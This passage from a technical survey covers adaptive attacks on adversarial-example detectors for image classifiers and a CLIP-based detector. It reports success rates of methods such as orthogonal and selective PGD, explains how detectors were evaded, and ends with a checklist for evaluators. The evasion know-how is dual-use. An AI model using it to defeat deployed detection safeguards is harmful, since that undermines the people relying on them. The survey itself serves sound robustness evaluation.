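Three more detectors used principal component analysis, which rewrites a picture as a mixture of patterns ordered from common to rare. One relied on a difference in the rare patterns, which were far more present in attacked digits because the border of an MNIST picture is nearly always black and the attacks had changed it slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. The remaining detector was the MMD test on batches.

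An adaptive test can easily mislead. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. The attack failed because its loss used the network's probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no constant could balance the loss against the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner then drew several copies of the network with different units switched off and looked for a picture that every copy mislabelled. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

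Carlini and Wagner counted a detector as bypassed if people couldn't see the attack's changes to the image, and they set no fixed limit on the size of those changes. Against the dropout detector on CIFAR-10, the average change had an $L_2$ size of 1.1, more than twice the limit of 0.5 that later papers use. Many of those images would count as failed attacks today, and Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they hadn't completely broken.

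Their kernel density result also disagrees with the original. On CIFAR-10, they found that 80% of adversarial examples had a higher density than the corresponding clean pictures, whereas Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for 92% under an attack of the same name. The score evidently depends on the network and the attack's settings.

By 2020, more papers included adaptive tests, but these were often too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* broke 13 recent defences of various kinds, although their developers had tried to test them adaptively.

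Bryniarski and colleagues then attacked four detectors that nobody had broken:

- The honeypot defence trains hidden weaknesses into the classifier. Attacks tend to find these first, and the detector recognises the activations they produce.
- DLA, by Sperl and colleagues, trains a second network on the classifier's activations.
- SID compares the classifier with a copy that sees a transformed picture, and flags the input if their predictions differ too much.
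- SPAM looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels, a technique for finding hidden messages in pictures.

The target of each attack was a wrong label chosen at random for that picture. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier returned that label and the detector accepted the picture. The table gives success rates at a 5% false alarm rate. SPAM's results are for ImageNet, and the others are for CIFAR-10.

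| Detector | Best attack in the original paper, 0.01 | Selective PGD, 0.01 | Orthogonal PGD, 0.01 | Orthogonal PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 100% |
| SID | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% |
| SPAM | 3% | not run | 98.8% | 100% |

A budget of 0.01 is about 2.6/255. At 8/255, the better of the two attacks succeeded 62% to 98% of the time, even with a threshold that flagged half of all clean pictures. The SPAM result applies to its features rather than to the published detector, because the attackers replaced the detector's final stage with a small neural network. The DLA result is a reason not to rely on one attack, because at the smaller budget the simpler selective version succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal one.

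### RLT and BEYOND under adaptive attacks

With a perturbation size of 8/255 and a 5% false alarm rate, RLT had a system robust accuracy of 99.27% on CIFAR-10 under ordinary PGD. Yun and colleagues also tested it against an attacker who knew everything about the detector. The next table gives system robust accuracy, counting only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

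| Attack at 8/255 | 5% false alarms | 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal PGD | 33.70% | 80.77% |
| Weighted objective, $\lambda$ = 0.25 | 23.39% | 74.83% |
| Weighted objective, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 22.64% | 73.00% |
| Weighted objective, $\lambda$ = 1 | 20.72% | 68.53% |
| Weighted objective, $\lambda$ = 1, adversarially trained classifier | 93.32% | 96.32% |

RLT alone therefore stops only about a fifth of these attacks at a usable threshold, and the true share is probably lower. The strongest attack used the largest weight tested, so a larger weight might work better. The 20.72% is also an average over five runs with a standard deviation of about 8 points, so at least one run must have scored 17% or less. A real attacker would keep the best result for each picture.

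Here the weighted objective did more damage than orthogonal PGD, so the newer attack isn't always stronger. Combining RT and LT helps, since using only one of them roughly halved the 33.70% under orthogonal PGD.

BEYOND, which compares altered copies of the input in a second model, did worse than RLT at this budget. Orthogonal PGD left it with 13.80% at a 5% false alarm rate. At the smaller budget of 0.01, BEYOND did better than RLT, with 88.38% against 75.40%. The same comparison lists DLA at 62.60% under orthogonal PGD at that budget, but selective PGD would have left DLA with 17%. Such tables may therefore make the older detectors look better than they are, and the same could be true of RLT and BEYOND.

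#### Is 93% plausible?

With an adversarially trained classifier, RLT protected 93.3% to 93.6% of the pictures that the classifier labels correctly without an attack, depending on the weight. Suppose the classifier labels 85% of clean pictures correctly, which is typical after adversarial training. Then 79% of all pictures are correct at first and safe under this attack. False alarms can remove at most another 5 points, so the robust accuracy with detection is at least 74%.

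The $\epsilon/2$ theorem implies that a slow classifier could then reach 74% robust accuracy at 4/255. The record model probably reaches about 85% at that perturbation size, so the claim doesn't imply a breakthrough. But 74% is still high for a ResNet-110, which has only 1.7 million weights. Amini and colleagues measured a network with 84.59% clean accuracy that reached 68.88% at 4/255.

There is another reason to be cautious about the 93%. One of the adversarially trained classifiers in the paper has a robust accuracy of 55.88% without RLT. If this is the classifier behind the 93%, and its clean accuracy is 85%, the attacker can fool it on about a third of the pictures it would otherwise classify correctly. RLT would have to flag about 80% of those, but it flags only about 20% when it protects an ordinary classifier. Perhaps a robust classifier forces the attacker to spend so much of the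 perturbation budget on changing the label that little remains for evading the detector. Or the attack's weighted objective may have wasted the budget. Running selective and orthogonal PGD against RLT and the robust classifier together would help show which explanation is right.

Elsewhere, Yun and colleagues report a system robust accuracy of 83.08% for the same classifier, apparently counting all attacked pictures. In the same results, they report 77.44% for RLT with a classifier whose own robust accuracy is only 6.84%. Under the weighted objective, RLT with an ordinary classifier stayed below 75% even at a 50% false alarm rate, so those results may come from a very lenient false alarm target or a weaker attack.

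To check for hidden gradients, Yun and colleagues ran SimBA, an attack that needs only the classifier's outputs. With 1,000 queries, it reduced the undefended classifier to 5.54%, while the system with RLT kept 97.62%. However, SimBA never used the detector's score, so it is another standard attack and can reveal hidden gradients in the classifier but not in the detector.

### Perturbation Forgery and USAD

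Wang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.909 for Perturbation Forgery in their own white-box test. Perturbation Forgery detected 0.0% of the adversarial examples when Zhou and colleagues attacked it. Their USAD test flagged 44.8% of batches under the same kind of attack, and its PCD component alone flagged 41.5%.

The two results for Perturbation Forgery can both be right. A detector with an AUROC of 0.909 can miss every attack at any false alarm rate up to about 9%, by the limit on the miss rate given earlier. The attacks may also differ in strength. Zhou and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with an adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed perturbation budget and searches for the smallest change that works. The attack ran for 200 steps per picture and used a separate evasion term for each detector.

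The average change had an $L_2$ size of 0.072. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a third of one colour level per value, so saving the pictures as ordinary image files might undo many of the attacks. A detector that looks for visible traces of a perturbation has very little to find. The comparison doesn't include a run without the evasion term, so it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the attacker's knowledge of the detector.

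The 0.0% and the 44.8% also measure different things. Perturbation Forgery judges single pictures, while USAD judged batches of 50 in which every picture was adversarial. Suppose a single-input detector raises an alarm for a batch whenever it flags at least one of the 50 pictures, and that its decisions are independent. It would then match USAD's result by catching only 1.2% of attacks, since

$$1 - (1 - 0.012)^{50} \approx 0.45.$$

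To keep false alarms to 5% of clean batches, as USAD does, a detector that flags individual pictures could flag only 0.1% of clean ones. USAD clearly did better than a detector that caught nothing, but its 44.8% doesn't mean it would recognise 45 of 100 separate attacks.

USAD's reported detection rate depends heavily on the attack. With batches of 50, it detected every batch from an adaptive version of PGD at 4/255, but fewer than half of those from the Carlini-Wagner attack. That attack used one fixed weight for evasion and stopped at images just past the decision boundary, where PCD is most sensitive. An attacker who aimed for more confident mistakes might therefore reduce USAD's detection rate further.

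### The vision-language detector

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also examine attacks that take their detector for CLIP into account. In their main tests, the attacker has the vision-language model's weights, class prompts and gradients, but the attack targets only the class scores. The strong detection rates from those tests therefore apply to an attacker who ignores the detector.

The detector's design suggests what a demanding adaptive test should include. All its responses to general prompts come from one list of numbers, the model's features for the picture:

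$$s(x) = Z_T\, z_I(x),$$

where $z_I(x)$ contains the picture's features and $Z_T$ those of the prompts. If an attacker can give a truck almost the same features as a real photograph of a ship, the responses to every prompt will also match those of the ship. The numbers that depend on prompt categories, the prompt graph and the distance from clean responses will then look normal.

Only the stability numbers would remain, since they come from altered copies of the picture. An attacker can include those copies in the same search and match their features too. These steps don't block gradients, so an evaluator can run this attack with ordinary PGD. Experiments are needed to determine whether it fits within a small budget. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe the response patterns as a useful complementary signal and do not claim a complete defence.

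### A checklist for evaluators

1. Attack the classifier alone, then the detector alone. With a budget of 8/255, PGD should fool an ordinary classifier almost every time. It should also usually be able to push the detector's score below the threshold when the label doesn't matter. If either attack fails, look for a problem with the gradients before combining the aims.
2. Try several weights, far enough apart that the most damaging one lies inside the range. Weights from 0.01 to 100 are a reasonable start. Run selective and orthogonal PGD as well, and aim at the exact score that the deployed detector uses. When Yun and colleagues attacked only RT or only LT, RLT's system robust accuracy at a 50% false alarm rate was 72% to 73%, compared with 68.5% when they attacked the combined score.
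3. Use several random starts, and count a picture as lost if any attack from any start succeeds. If five starts each leave a different fifth of the pictures standing, the average is 20% but the attacker wins on all of them.
4. Check both conditions after every step and save any picture that meets them, because later steps can undo a success. Double the number of steps until the result stops changing.
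5. Run a gradient-free attack that uses both the classifier's output and the detector's score.
6. Look for the signs of hidden gradients described earlier for purifiers. In particular, a much larger budget should bring system robust accuracy close to zero. If the detector is random, average the gradients over many draws.
7. Round the attacked pictures to whole colour levels before scoring them, unless the real system accepts unrounded values.
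8. Report results at low false alarm rates. Carlini and Wagner recommend giving at least the detection rate at 1%. A system robust accuracy of 80% at a 50% false alarm rate is of little practical use.
9. State which pictures count, give the clean accuracy, and compare the result with the best classifier at half the budget.
10. Test on more than handwritten digits and publish the code. The code for seven of Carlini and Wagner's ten detectors was unavailable, so they had to rebuild those detectors first.

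AI agents can do part of this work. In AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark, they broke 37% of real published defences. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so current ones would probably break more.

### Attackers who don't compute gradients

A common objection is that such tests are harder to withstand than most real attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2023) argues that people who evade deployed systems mostly use simple tactics. If so, a detector's failure against orthogonal PGD may matter less than its developers fear.

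Detectors of adversarial perturbations offer little protection against crude edits, such as cropping or blurring a logo by hand, because these edits don't produce the faint, optimised perturbations that the detectors are designed to find. RLT flagged blurred pictures barely more often than unaltered ones. It flagged most pixelated pictures, but honest users upload those too.

It is far more useful against people who download published attack code and run it on the classifier. If 90% of attacks are ordinary PGD and 10% are adapted to the detector, RLT's results at a 5% false alarm rate suggest that the system would withstand roughly

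$$0.9 \times 99.3\% + 0.1 \times 20.7\% \approx 91\%$$

of them. If half are adapted, the share falls to 60%. The mix can change quickly, since one skilled person can publish an adaptive attack that everyone else then runs without computing anything new.

Keeping the trained detector secret doesn't stop an attacker from evading it. Carlini and Wagner tested a detection network that reads the classifier's inner layers. They gave the attacker access to the classifier and half the training data, but not to the detector, and the attacker used the data to build a substitute detector. The attack succeeded 84% of the time, and 98% of the time when the changes to the input were 28% larger. For the kernel density detector on MNIST, the attacker needed only 5% of the training data, and the changes didn't have to be any larger than with full access.
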